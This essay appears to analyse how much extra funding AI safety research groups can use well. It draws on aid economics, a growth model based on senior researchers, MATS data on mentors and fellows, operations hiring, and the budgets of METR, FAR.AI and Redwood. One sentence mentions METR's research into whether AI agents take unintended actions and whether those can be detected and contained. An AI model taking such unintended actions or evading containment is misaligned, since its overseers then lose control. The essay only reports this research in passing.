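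Adler treats absorptive capacity as an amount that depends on the return an investor will accept, which makes it closer to room for more funding than to a limit on the speed of growth. Time matters because the complementary inputs are scarce mainly in the short run. A country can train more engineers, but training them by next year is either impossible or so expensive that the investment is no longer worthwhile.

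Adler also tried to explain why lenders complained that they couldn't find good projects in poor countries, even though existing capital there seemed to earn high returns. He quotes an estimate by the economist Simon Kuznets of about 14%, against 7% in rich countries. Adler argued that returns in poor countries start high but fall steeply as investment increases, because the complementary inputs run out.

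A later definition, from Bourguignon and Sundberg (2007), adds side effects. It describes absorptive capacity as the ability to use more aid without pronounced inefficiency in public spending and without causing adverse effects (quoted in *Aid absorption*, a review hosted by the British government). In AI safety, a newly funded group could cause such an effect by hiring the best supervisor away from another group, leaving that group's juniors with nobody to guide them.

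Researchers disagree about how soon aid reaches the limit. *Measuring absorptive capacity constraints to foreign aid* (Feeny and de Silva, 2012) notes that many studies find diminishing returns to aid. *The Millennium Challenge Account* (Clemens and Radelet, 2005) examines a proposed American programme that could give a well-governed poor country $250–300 million a year or more. Based on 40 years of experience with aid, it concludes that this amount alone was unlikely to be too much for most of the candidate countries. The two findings are compatible, because returns can diminish for a long time before more aid stops being worth giving.

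### What extra money bought in road-building

Roads allow a cleaner test because outsiders can compare their cost per kilometre. *On the Capacity to Absorb Public Investment* (Gurara, Kpodar and colleagues, 2020), an International Monetary Fund paper, examines 3,322 road projects in 99 developing countries, with contracts dated between 1984 and 2008. It compares the cost per kilometre with the country's total public investment as a share of GDP, adjusting for the type of work, terrain, rainfall, source of finance, conflict and other factors. If a government was investing more than its officials and contractors could handle, similar roads should have cost more.

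Costs fell at first as public investment rose, possibly because very small programmes are inefficient too, but they began to rise once investment reached about 10% of GDP. In the countries that got the least infrastructure for their spending, they began to rise at about 7%. An increase in public investment from 8% to 15% of GDP was associated with a 38% rise in the cost per kilometre in those countries, compared with only 3% in the others.

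Suppose a road budget grows in the same proportion, nearly doubling. At those prices, it would buy about 36% more road in the least efficient countries and 82% more in the rest. Each extra dollar in the least efficient countries would buy about 41 cents' worth of road at the old price, even though a government could truthfully report that it had spent the whole budget on roads.

Gurara and colleagues distinguish the level of investment (velocity) from a sharp increase in it (acceleration). They found that costs rose especially strongly during investment booms. In Ethiopia, one of their examples, public investment rose from 11% of GDP in 2010 to 16% by 2016, while the average cost overrun rose from 58% to 76%. Incomplete or altered designs explained the overruns in about 92% of the projects that went over budget, which suggests a shortage of people to plan the work properly.

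The main regressions adjust for differences between regions but not for every lasting difference between countries, so some of the apparent effect of high investment could come from other characteristics of the countries that invest a lot. *Too much and too fast?*, by Presbitero, who also worked on the road paper, used another measure, the success of World Bank projects approved between 1970 and 2007 in 80 countries. It found that projects carried out while public investment was scaling up were less likely to succeed, but the effect was relatively small and unrelated to large aid flows.

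The effect these results describe probably applies to research nonprofits too, but not at the same size. A 20-person group can recruit from universities and companies around the world, whereas a government can't hire a new civil service from abroad, so a good nonprofit may be able to grow much faster than any country's public investment. Because the road study covers whole countries, it is a better guide to the field than to one group. When several funders expand many safety groups at once, those groups compete for the same senior researchers, much as ministries compete for the same engineers.

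### A growth limit for a research group

Penrose's argument leads to a simple formula if we replace managers with senior researchers. Suppose a group has S seniors who each supervise m juniors, and training takes T years. If the juniors are spread evenly across those years, mS/T of them finish each year. A share f of those become seniors in the group, and the rest leave. A share a of the existing seniors also leaves each year.

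The group therefore gains fmS/T seniors a year and loses aS. Dividing the difference by S gives the growth rate:

**g = fm/T − a**

If every senior always supervises m juniors, the whole group grows at this rate.

A hypothetical group of five seniors and 15 juniors costs $5 million a year, or $250,000 per person. Each senior can supervise three juniors (m = 3), training takes three years (T = 3), half of the juniors who finish it become seniors (f = 0.5), and 10% of seniors leave each year (a = 0.1). In an average year, five juniors finish training, 2.5 of them become seniors, and half a senior leaves, so the number of seniors rises 40%, from five to seven. Seven seniors can supervise 21 juniors, which makes a group of 28 people costing $7 million. The group can therefore spend about $2 million more next year and spend it well.

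If a donor gave it another $10 million for that year, it could pay 60 people but would still have only seven seniors. Each would have to supervise seven or eight juniors.

The numbers are illustrative. The table shows how changing one of them at a time affects the growth rate and how much more the $5 million group could spend well next year.

| Assumption | Starting value | Less favourable | More favourable |
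|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors per senior (m) | 3 | 2: 23%, $1.2M | 5: 73%, $3.7M |
| Share who become senior (f) | 50% | 25%: 15%, $0.8M | 75%: 65%, $3.3M |
| Years of training (T) | 3 | 5: 20%, $1.0M | 2: 65%, $3.3M |
| Seniors who leave each year (a) | 10% | 20%: 30%, $1.5M | none: 50%, $2.5M |
| Seniors hired from outside | none | – | one a year: 60%, $3.0M |

The group shrinks by 10% a year with all four of the less favourable values, and nearly triples with the four more favourable ones and no outside hires. A funder therefore can't use the formula to find a group's limit without knowing a lot about the group. The formula is more useful as a list of questions to ask, such as what happened to the juniors who joined three years ago.

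The assumptions also affect each other. A senior who takes on five juniors instead of three has less time for each. If the share who become senior falls from 50% to 30% as a result, the group still grows at 40%, no faster than before.

A group can grow faster by hiring seniors from outside. One such hire a year adds 20 percentage points to the growth of a group with five seniors. But Penrose, like Cohen and Levinthal, gives reasons to expect a slow start. If the new senior can supervise only one junior in the first year, the group can use an additional $2.5 million that year instead of $3 million. Recruiting from a university or an AI company can add a supervisor to the field, while recruiting from another safety group mostly moves an existing one.

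A new organization has to rely almost entirely on outside hires. Resolution could not reach its target of 40 to 80 staff within two years by training its own senior staff, because that training takes three years. The formula is of little use in a case like this, where the speed of growth depends on how many experienced people the founders can persuade to join and how well they already work together.

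Even for an established group, the 40% doesn't compound year after year. Juniors who join in the first year don't finish training until the fourth, so promotions stay at 2.5 a year until then.

| Year | Seniors | Total staff | Growth | Spending above the original $5M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | – | – |
| 1 | 7 | 28 | 40% | $2.0M |
| 2 | 8.8 | 35 | 26% | $3.8M |
| 3 | 10.4 | 42 | 18% | $5.4M |

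If the group grew 40% every year, it would have 55 people by year 3 instead of 42. Growth picks up in year 4, when the first large intake finishes training, and averages about 28% a year over the long run. The group grows quickly, then slows down while its new hires learn the job, which is a version of the Penrose effect.

The extra $10 million is five times what the group can add next year, but it would pay for the whole expansion in the first two years and most of it in the third.

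### Higher salaries and money in the bank

A group can always spend more right away by raising salaries. If the 20-person group raised every salary by $50,000, it would spend another $1 million a year. Whether it had absorbed that money would depend on what the higher pay changed.

If the raise only cuts senior departures from 10% to 5% a year, the group keeps an extra quarter of a senior each year, at $4 million per senior. If it instead persuades more newly trained juniors to stay, so that 70% become seniors instead of 50%, the group gains one more senior a year for its $1 million. The raise might also attract outsiders who would have refused the old salary. If it doesn't change anyone's decisions or work, the group has spent $1 million without absorbing any of it.

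Higher pay can therefore increase absorptive capacity, and a group that loses its best trainees to AI companies may have few better uses for money than raising salaries. But if every safety group raises pay to compete for the same people, much of the money will go toward paying more for the same research, as happened with roads. Raising pay works better if it brings in good researchers from outside the field.

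Adler objected to measuring a country's absorptive capacity by how much its investment had grown. Investment might have risen because more aid was available, and some of it might have earned less than an acceptable return. The same caution applies to funding announcements by safety groups. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* presents the commitments as enabling a significant expansion of research and field-building. The commitments are good evidence of what funders were willing to pay for, but assessing how much FAR.AI can absorb would require looking at the work that follows.

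Now suppose the group receives $10 million, spends $2 million next year and banks the other $8 million. It has absorbed only $2 million so far, but on the growth path in the table, it would spend the rest within the following two years without lowering its standards. An evaluator who looked only at that first year would miss this and conclude that the group was heavily overfunded.

The reserve might even help the group grow faster, because a senior researcher is more likely to leave a secure job for three years of guaranteed funding than for one. But if the group has no plausible hiring plan, or has saved far more than it could use in several years of growth, another donor's money would probably do more good elsewhere.

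Experience with aid gives some support to spreading money over time. Clemens and Radelet looked at countries that would have been good candidates for the American programme in the 1970s and went on to use aid well. These countries had received stable, moderately large commitments for decades. Clemens and Radelet thought it was probably wishful thinking to hope that a short burst of money would start rapid development. But these countries were all success stories, so we don't know how many others received equally steady aid and did badly.

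## Supervision of junior researchers

How fast a research group can grow depends heavily on its *supervision ratio*, the number of junior researchers one senior researcher can guide without the quality of the work falling. New junior researchers take up senior researchers' time long before they save any. A senior researcher has to help them choose a question, point out when an experiment can't answer it, read their drafts, and decide when to drop the project.

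Suppose a senior researcher can spend 20 hours a week on supervision, and each junior needs five of those hours to do good work. Four juniors use all 20 hours, so adding a fifth cuts each junior's share to four. If each junior then does 20% less useful work, the five produce exactly as much as the four did, but the group spends another $250,000 a year (the cost per person in the earlier example). If each does 30% less, the group spends the same extra money and produces 12.5% less than it did with four.

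A group can much more easily take on a junior researcher who needs only one hour of supervision a week, so it will look for people like that. If it can't find any, it may sensibly leave the post open even though a donor has already paid for it, and more money for junior salaries wouldn't help.

Most researchers who need one hour of supervision a week once needed five. Each group would prefer that others do this training, but if every group hires only independent researchers, few juniors get the guidance that would make them independent, and the shortage of supervisors continues.

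### What employers told MATS

The most direct evidence on this comes from John Teichman of MATS, who interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. MATS chose the organizations from its own knowledge of the field and aimed to include funders, think tanks, AI companies, nonprofit and for-profit safety groups, and government bodies. Most of the interviews were about technical work, and only a few were about governance.

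Teichman found that technical organizations had too few senior people to supervise others. Even groups with money faced this limit, because each senior person could mentor only so many juniors before quality fell, and fast growth risked overwhelming the existing senior staff. These groups therefore hired people who needed very little guidance, typically experienced researchers who could set their own agenda and contribute right away.

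A bad hire is especially harmful when supervision is scarce, because they take up as many of a supervisor's hours as a good one would. Employers therefore relied most on their own experience of working with a candidate, or a trusted colleague's, and learned more from this than from publications or interviews. Fellowships, the short paid training programmes that MATS and others run, help employers partly by letting them watch someone work for months. But even three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

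Teichman also found strong demand for researchers who can quickly run experiments on someone else's agenda. This seems to conflict with the preference for people who set their own, unless employers mainly want people who can do either without much help. He reports that employers expected AI tools to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years.

Some larger organizations clearly had the supervisory capacity to take on more people, but internal caps on headcount prevented it.

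Teichman's findings are a synthesis of impressions. He doesn't say how many interviewees described a shortage of supervisors, how many funded posts were empty or how many juniors each senior was guiding, so his report can't be used to calculate a supervision ratio. He also conducted and analyzed every interview himself. When a commenter asked how well a similar 2024 MATS report had held up, the reply was that MATS hadn't formally checked.

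MATS has a stake in the answer, too. It trains researchers, and in its report it describes fellowships as crucial to hiring, thanks Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy for funding its programmes, and ends by asking for donations. However, the main finding is not especially convenient for MATS. If employers can't take on more juniors, a programme that mostly produces juniors isn't obviously what the field needs most. This makes the finding more credible than a call for more training places would have been.

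### More than 2,000 fellows a year

The supply of junior researchers is large. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of writing on hiring published up to late April, Weronika Zurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish technical research programmes in 2026. That is more than Abramovitch's rough estimate of 1,400 people working full-time on AI safety.

If 80% of those fellows stayed in the field, as MATS reports for its older alumni, and each senior researcher could guide three of them, they would need roughly 530 to 670 supervisors. The true number is probably lower, because some people complete more than one fellowship and, as Zurek points out, MATS may place its fellows better than most programmes. Even half that many would be a lot for a field this size to find in one year.

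Zurek also reports that many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants and that many admit fewer people than they have places for. Both claims rest on her own research, which she had not yet published.

Applicants apply to several programmes, so the share of people who get a place somewhere can be much higher than 3% even if each programme accepts only 3% of its applicants. If 1,000 people each applied to the same ten programmes, with 30 places each, every programme would accept 3% of its applicants, but 300 people, or 30%, would get a place. If every programme accepted exactly 3%, a total of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would imply about 67,000 to 83,000 applications, and it is hard to believe that so many separate people applied.

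The empty places are more informative, because a programme that leaves places unfilled is not short of places at that moment, and probably not short of money for stipends either. It may have left them empty because the remaining applicants weren't good enough, as Zurek suspects of some governance programmes. Mentors may also have declined to take another person, or reviewers may have been too cautious. Zurek doesn't report how many places were empty or why, so her figures are compatible with a shortage of supervisors but are not good evidence for one.

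Her review does not independently support Teichman's account either, because it cites his interviews for the shortage of senior researchers and, as she warns, draws heavily on MATS outside the section on grantmaking. However, she reports that BlueDot, another training organization, reached a similar conclusion.

### How MATS grew

MATS's published data on its cohorts show how one programme expanded. The figures below come from its *Summer 2022*, *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026* pages, its review of the winter 2023–24 cohort and, for summer 2024, its profile of the fellow Cody Rushing.

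| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 23 | 2.7 |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | about 2.3 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 (planned) | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The winter 2023–24 review gives the number of mentors as 20 in one place but lists 23 by name in another. Between the first and last rows, the number of fellows roughly quadrupled while the number of mentors rose 14-fold. MATS grew by finding more mentors, and the average mentor now has far fewer fellows.

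Applications to mentor at MATS suggest that mentors could have taken more fellows. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor and together wanted 223 fellows, or about 2.6 each, but MATS expected to admit 80. The following summer, 115 people applied to mentor and MATS used 57. If those 57 had wanted as many fellows each as the winter applicants, they would have taken nearly 150, but MATS had 98 fellows.

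MATS had enough people willing to mentor, but it may still have been short of good ones. A panel of 12 advisers rated the winter mentor applicants, and MATS generally accepted those who scored at least 7 out of 10, plus some between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied. In September it advertised for someone to run mentor selection, and MATS's *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026) lists headhunting mentors as the first duty. With twice as many volunteers as it uses, MATS would hardly need to headhunt if the people it most wanted were already applying.

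Funding has also limited MATS. In winter 2023–24, it could not afford as many fellows as its mentors wanted, even after cutting the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which paid for about 18 more people. A programme can therefore be short of funding while the employers that hire its fellows are short of supervisors.

These employers can be short of supervisors even though many researchers are willing to mentor, because mentoring a fellow is a much smaller commitment than hiring someone. A MATS mentor gets a research assistant for 10 to 12 weeks, and MATS provides the housing and office and does much of the administration, whereas an employer has to find useful work for a new colleague for years. A researcher might take two fellows every summer and still have no room for a permanent junior. If that is common, programmes like MATS can add trained juniors much faster than the field adds supervised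 jobs for them.

So far, most MATS alumni seem to find work in the field. MATS reports that 80% of those who finished before 2025 were working in AI safety or security by May 2026. A later MATS figure, for everyone who finished before 2026, is 75%. This is some evidence against the most pessimistic view of how many people the field can absorb, though MATS selects unusually strong applicants, many of whom might have found such jobs anyway.

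### How much time a fellow takes

MATS currently promises fellows at least one hour a week with their mentor, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. Arrangements vary a good deal. In MATS's *Autumn 2026*, two of the biosecurity mentors offer one meeting of 30 to 60 minutes a week, and another offers two half-hour meetings and says he will not debug code. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group in Berkeley, fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and two or three hours is not uncommon.

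Supervision takes more time than meetings alone. Fellows in winter 2023–24 estimated how long their mentors spent communicating with them each week. The median was two hours and the mean was three. These estimates exclude the time mentors spent alone thinking about a fellow's project or reading a draft.

MATS also asked the mentors of that cohort where they would have found the time for an additional fellow. Of those mentors, 95% said it would have come partly from their own projects, and only 20% said it would have come from time with their other fellows. The group had at most 23 people, but the answers suggest revising the simple account of the supervision ratio, because seniors seem to give up research before they give juniors less attention. Adding a junior may then mean that the senior writes fewer papers, a loss that doesn't appear in the budgets funders see.

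The number of junior researchers one person can supervise also varies. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside AI models) at Google DeepMind, has worked with about 60 MATS fellows. For winter 2023–24 he took 30 people into a remote training phase of about a month and kept ten for the main programme, based mostly on a two-week research sprint they did in pairs. Teaching a group first takes less of a mentor's time per person than individual meetings, and it gave him better evidence than an application form, but few mentors have built anything similar.

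### Three cohorts a year

MATS ran its first autumn cohort this year as part of a move to three fellowships a year, which it describes as a way to expand capacity. If the cohorts are all the same size, this increases the number of annual places by half. It may also bring in mentors who are unavailable in summer.

A mentor who takes part in all three cohorts supervises for about 34 weeks of the year. According to MATS, about three-quarters of fellows continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, in which mentors keep advising them, though less often. If three-quarters of fellows stay for another six months, a mentor who accepts one fellow per cohort has an average of 1.8 fellows at any time over the year, more than half of them in extensions. A third cohort therefore takes more of the mentors' time than its ten weeks imply, and any plan for a fourth should first account for the extensions.

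### Research managers

MATS also tries to make better use of mentors' time. In autumn 2023, its staff began holding mandatory weekly check-ins with each fellow mentored by Ethan Perez. They asked about the project's progress, any obstacles and any feedback for Perez, then sent him a short report. Perez thought these reports gave him almost all the value of his own individual check-ins. MATS called this work *research management* and extended it to most of the winter 2023–24 cohort, replacing an optional coaching service that had worked mostly with fellows and rarely with mentors.

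MATS surveyed mentors and fellows at the end of that programme. The median mentor reported that research management helped them accomplish 10% more and gave them four more productive hours over the ten weeks, and valued it at $3,000. The median fellow also reported accomplishing 10% more, reported gaining ten productive hours, and valued it at $1,000.

The median saving of four hours would have covered only a fifth of the mentor time needed for one more fellow, since the median fellow took two hours a week, or 20 over the programme. On average, mentors saved 8.9 hours and a fellow took 30, so the mean saving would have covered less than a third. When MATS asked mentors whether they would have provided the same support themselves, 57% said probably not. Research managers in that cohort seem to have done more to improve supervision than to let mentors take on more fellows, because much of what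 they did would otherwise not have happened.

The survey is almost three years old, and its figures are all people's guesses about their own productivity. The job has also grown. MATS's *Research Manager* advertisement now lists giving feedback on papers and sometimes joining a research team in a supporting role, which could save a mentor considerably more than four hours.

Research managers are scarce too. Zurek lists them among the hardest senior research roles to fill, though she argues that a great research manager need not be a great researcher. However, 40% of the winter mentors who had a research manager thought that person could use more research experience. Research managers also need managers of their own. According to MATS's *Senior Research Manager* advertisement, each senior manager starts with a team of three or four.

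### Whether selection is too strict

Zurek reads the low acceptance rates differently and thinks the programmes may be losing many promising people for fairly random reasons. Some receive thousands of applications per cohort, so reviewers have little time for each, and even the best assessments predict performance only moderately well. If she is right, part of the apparent shortage of people who can work independently comes from poor selection.

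*MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of MATS's own data, gives her argument some support. It compares applications with the ratings mentors later gave the fellows, and concludes that applications explain at most about 25% of the variation in ratings, although the figures for the three cohorts in the comparison were 8%, 34% and 26%. Scores on a general programming test helped predict who got in but had almost no relation to the ratings. Average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four cohorts, with no visible jump when MATS partly centralised its review of applications.

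These results are weaker than they look because only admitted fellows were rated. A test can be good at screening out applicants who would have struggled even if it doesn't distinguish among those who passed a strict selection. The ratings are also crude. Mentors scored fellows on four qualities, but the scores were so closely correlated that they amount to a single overall impression.

There is better evidence that MATS turns away people its own mentors would accept. *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of the same analysis, reports that 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and that mentors ranked 189 of them as people they would like to work with. MATS made offers to 126 of those (5.7% of applicants) and put the other 63 on a waiting list. At MATS's winter 2027 stipend and compute allowance, funding all 63 would cost about $2.7 million before housing, travel and staff,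 a very small sum relative to the field's budget. But a mentor with time for one fellow might rank three, so the waiting list doesn't prove that anyone had time to supervise these people.

In its winter 2023–24 review, MATS described the applicants it narrowly rejected as generally quite talented. It now says that it routinely admits people who have applied several times. Some of them must have improved between applications, but others may have been good enough the first time.

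MATS gives other reasons for strict filtering. It expects most of its impact to come from a few exceptional people and regards mentors' time as its scarcest resource, so it would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one. In that cohort, 74% of mentors would otherwise have spent the time on their own research, so a fellow who does merely decent work may not be worth an excellent researcher's time.

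Zurek and MATS therefore agree that good people are being turned away, but disagree about whether admitting them would be worth the resources required. The evidence that selection is noisy is fairly strong. There is hardly any evidence on whether the next 50 people would achieve enough to justify their mentors' time, because no programme seems to have admitted them and tracked the results. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that areas such as AI control and interpretability have enough promising ideas to absorb many more people. That may well be true, but junior researchers with promising ideas still need someone to notice when their experiments are going wrong.

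Zurek suggests that a programme could tell applicants who narrowly miss out that they met its standard, and send them straight to the interview stage at a similar programme. This would reduce the waste from noisy selection, and would need no extra supervision until a programme admits them.

Programmes with empty places and willing mentors could test whether their admissions bar is too high. They could fill some of those places with randomly chosen applicants from just below the bar, without telling mentors which fellows these were, and compare the two groups' ratings at the end. If the groups did about equally well, the bar was too high. If the extra fellows took twice as much mentoring time and produced half as much work, the programmes would have a much better reason to leave places empty than they have now.

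## Managers, operations staff and hiring standards

Besides supervisors, a growing research group can run short of people to handle payroll, organise hiring and decide which project gets the next engineer. In a group of eight, the founders can do this work between experiments. By the time the group has 20 people, they usually can't, and its next useful hire may be a manager or operations worker rather than a researcher.

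### What groups want at different sizes

The clearest evidence on this comes from interviews MATS held in the winter and spring of 2024 with 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organizations and funders. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by yams, Jones and colleagues, uses these interviews to divide the people safety groups hire into three types. *Connectors* come up with new research directions by linking theory to experiments. *Iterators* run experiments quickly and learn from each one. *Amplifiers* know enough about the research to be useful, but are best at managing people and projects or at communicating.

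| Employer | Wants most | Wants next |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with under 10 full-time staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Groups with 10–30 full-time staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Safety teams at AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |

Most of the small groups existed to pursue one founder's ideas, so they had little use for a second person with a different vision. They also had little need for managers, because the founders could manage the staff themselves and money was generally short. The need for amplifiers became strong when a group reached around 20 staff.

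If one person can manage seven others, a founder can run a group of eight alone. A group of 20 needs two managers besides the founder, and a group of 50 needs six. Researchers promoted to these posts have less time for research, while managers hired from outside have to be taught how the group works, as Penrose described.

Several growing groups wanted a manager who also had strong research vision. They found that people with such vision tended to be worse at compromise, so they looked mainly for people skills and some familiarity with AI safety.

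The thresholds of 10 and 20 are rough. The 31 interviewees included funders, strategists and AI company staff, so only some of them ran groups of these sizes. Yams and colleagues also reported a general consensus without counting how many interviewees held each view. The finding that small groups lacked money is also old, and Coefficient's funding for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding is on track to be about six times its 2024 level this year.

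### Which posts outsiders can fill

In 2024, the prospects for recruiting managers from other fields seemed fairly good. yams and colleagues thought that the general job market had plenty of amplifiers, and that safety groups often hired them successfully even when they had little background in AI safety. Still, too few were joining to meet demand.

Zurek's review, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, is less optimistic about some of these posts. She reports that groups can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside the field. Programme managers and people who recruit and develop researchers generally need to know the field already, because they have to judge which projects and people matter. In a small group, nearly every operations post needs some of this knowledge, probably because each person does several jobs.

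The most damaging vacancy may be head of operations. Without someone to coordinate recruitment and set up systems for a larger staff, a group may be unable to add researchers even when it has found them. Zurek interviewed five senior operations professionals and found that employers wanted people with both experience and commitment to the mission, but mostly had to choose between the two.

Some of the shortage may also be hidden, because when a group can't find a leader, a researcher may take over out of duty. The post is then filled, but the group has a reluctant manager and one fewer researcher.

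Zurek had been in the field for only four months when she wrote the review. Commenters disputed her claim that there are almost no outside pools of people with field-building experience. She told the first commenter that such people exist but have no common job title or community through which an employer could find them. Another disagreed, pointing to the environmental, labour, religious and health movements, where tens of thousands of people do this work and belong to networks that an employer could search. Neither side had evidence on whether these people could do the work in AI safety without years of exposure to the field.

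Policy groups face other hiring barriers that higher pay can't quickly remove. Work on American policy often requires living in Washington, and some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree.

### The 2026 interviews

In 2026, people trying to enter the field conducted two rounds of interviews on these questions. For the first round, they approached about 20 organizations and got seven interviews and one written response. Two of the interviews were with the same person, so the findings come from at most seven people, mostly from field-building and governance groups.

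People most often got operations jobs through personal connections. Employers disagreed about whether to look first for commitment to the mission or for professional skill, so one group might interview a candidate whom another would reject at the first screen. The head of one small research group said that operations hiring was not among its main problems because it had recently filled its post through a referral.

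Several interviewees thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks. A commenter who had run a small safety group doubted this, at least without a lot of individual mentoring. He thought an organization could hire an accountant who didn't understand its strategy but would then have to limit how far that person could be promoted. Another commenter, who ran a career course full of experienced professionals who wanted such jobs, asked for introductions to the employers who reportedly couldn't find them. A third suggested looking at what organizations actually spend on these roles instead of asking them what difficulties they have.

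The second round had 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to move into AI safety and seven with leaders or recruiters. One organization received 670 applications for one special-projects post. One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Most of the professionals came forward after reading the first article, so the sample probably has too many people with bad experiences, and it can't be used to estimate how common slow hiring is.

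The organisers of a new residency for generalists (people who run programmes, operations and organisations) offered a third account, based partly on conversations with about 30 senior leaders. They reported that research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom zero to five meet the core requirements. They counted about 300 fellowship places a year for non-research work, compared with 2,000 to 2,500 for research. They had a reason to emphasise the shortage, because they were advertising their own solution to it.

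One hiring manager in the second round gave a very different figure, saying they regularly found at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready for the next stage. The two accounts are compatible if many people look good on paper but few pass the later tests. At one organization, candidates with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. If that is common, some groups are rejecting good people before they reach a trial.

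### How a post attracts hundreds of people and stays empty

Suppose 500 people apply to be head of operations. One in ten has managed a growing organization, one in ten knows AI safety well, one in five would do well in a work trial, and half would accept the salary and location. If these qualities are unrelated, the expected number of people with all four is

**500 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5**

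The group would have to advertise twice, on average, to attract one suitable applicant. If it stopped requiring knowledge of AI safety, it could expect five suitable applicants from a single round. The true number per round with all four qualities is probably below 0.5, because people with long management careers tend not to have spent years in AI safety.

The number of applications also makes hiring harder. Reading 670 of them at five minutes each takes about 56 hours, before any interviews. A group that lacks operations staff has to take this time from its researchers, which is one way a shortage of operations staff can perpetuate itself. Recruiters also complained that some applicants had tailored their CVs so closely to the post that they couldn't discuss the experience listed on them.

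The group also has to decide how sure it must be before making an offer. Suppose a good head of operations is worth $100,000 a month to the group after salary, a bad one does $400,000 of damage before leaving, and finding someone better would take another six months. Compared with leaving the post empty for those six months, hiring a candidate with a 60% chance of being good gains an average of $200,000. Hiring one with a 30% chance loses an average of $100,000, and the break-even point is a 40% chance.

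Employers who remember one disastrous hire but never estimate what they lose by leaving a post empty will set their hiring standards too high. Some people in the second round of interviews said they preferred a vacancy to the risk of a bad hire. A commenter who had worked in financial services wrote that employers there usually treated the vacancy as the bigger risk. Neither preference is right for every post. A bad head of operations can damage a ten-person group much more than a bad junior manager can damage a bank, but a group that small also suffers more from lacking a good head of operations.

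### "Talent-constrained" and "funding-constrained"

Organizations often describe themselves with one of these phrases, as though each had a single bottleneck. The phrases are more useful as statements about a trade. Imagine offering the head of a group either one more employee of a particular kind, with the salary already covered, or a sum of money. The sum at which the two offers are equally attractive is the *price* of that hire to the group:

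**price of a hire = value of the extra person ÷ value of an extra dollar**

Suppose a group has ten excellent junior applicants and enough supervisors, but no money. It could employ one of them for $250,000, so it would accept roughly that amount instead of a junior who worked for free. This group is funding-constrained for junior posts. Suppose it has also spent a year failing to find a head of operations. It is talent-constrained for that post, and might choose a good head of operations over $2 million because the money wouldn't help it find one.

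How much money an organization would give up for a good hire depends on its funding as well as on the supply of talent. If it receives a large grant that it can't use well, an extra dollar is worth less to it, so it would give up more dollars for a hire even though the number of good candidates hasn't changed. When leaders report that the field's bottleneck has moved from funding to talent, part of the reason may be that they have more funding.

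A talent shortage can also depend on the salary offered. Zurek notes that technical posts typically pay better than fieldbuilding ones, and that running an AI safety organization often brings little extra reward compared with doing research. A group that can't fill a management post at a modest salary can't conclude that more money wouldn't help until it has tried offering a higher one.

In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recorded around the middle of 2025, Redwood Research leaders Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt discussed a trade-off between money and staff time: whether to spend $1 million on a dataset. Shlegeris thought that a staff member working full-time for two weeks could plausibly halve the price, and that this was probably worth doing. Greenblatt was tempted to pay the full price to get the research done sooner.

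A group with plenty of money and far too few good researchers might reasonably pay $500,000 to save one of them two weeks of work, even though those two weeks cost only about $10,000 at $250,000 a year. This would make sense only if the group valued that researcher's time at more than $13 million a year, about 50 times the cost of employing them.

Shlegeris also had reason to economise because he wasn't sure that funding would continue, although friends at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) seemed to think he should be. A group may therefore act as though it is short of money while its main funder believes it is short of people. If the funder wants it to spend more freely, a firm multi-year commitment may help more than encouragement.

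### METR and FAR.AI

METR began in 2022 as a division of the Alignment Research Center and became independent in December 2023, according to a copy of its Wikipedia article hosted by PrivacyTools. In 2024, its first full year of independence, it took in $13.6 million and spent $8.2 million, according to the tax filing data in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*.

The surplus of $5.4 million would have paid for about eight more months at the same rate of spending. The filing doesn't show whether the surplus arose because METR couldn't hire as fast as it raised money, because it was building a sensible reserve, or because a donor had paid for several years at once. Scott Alexander has suggested that METR could absorb another $10 million, which is more than it spent in all of 2024, though its budget may have grown a good deal since.

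METR says its research historically focused on what AI agents can do, and has more recently expanded to include whether they might take unintended actions and whether anyone could detect and contain them. Adding research areas can justify a larger budget, but it also gives senior staff more to coordinate.

FAR.AI shows how a funder can spread growth over several years. Longterm Wiki (2026) records a September 2025 grant from Coefficient of $28.7 million over three years, or about $9.6 million a year, to help expand FAR.AI's technical research team. The grant probably makes up most of the "over $30 million" that FAR.AI announced from several funders, so the group's growth may depend mainly on Coefficient.

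### Redwood Research grew, shrank and grew again

Redwood Research started its first AI safety project in mid-2021 with six or seven staff. In October of that year, it announced that it had ten and wanted to grow into a large lab. Its leaders planned to double the technical staff every six months. At that rate, six people would have become 192 by the end of 2023, but Redwood had four.

Shlegeris now calls the plan "ambitious and foolish". He recalls that money was available at the time, talented people were entering the field, and the crypto exchange FTX, whose founders were major donors, was near its peak. Redwood's leaders also expected to work out how to manage large numbers of safety researchers better than others had.

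| Date | Redwood's staff | Spending in the calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | 6 or 7 | – |
| October 2021 | 10 | – |
| Mid-2022 | about 20, including many interns | $12.8M |
| Late 2023 | 4 full-time | – |
| Low point after that | 2 | $2.9M in 2024 |
| Mid-2025 | 12 full-time | – |

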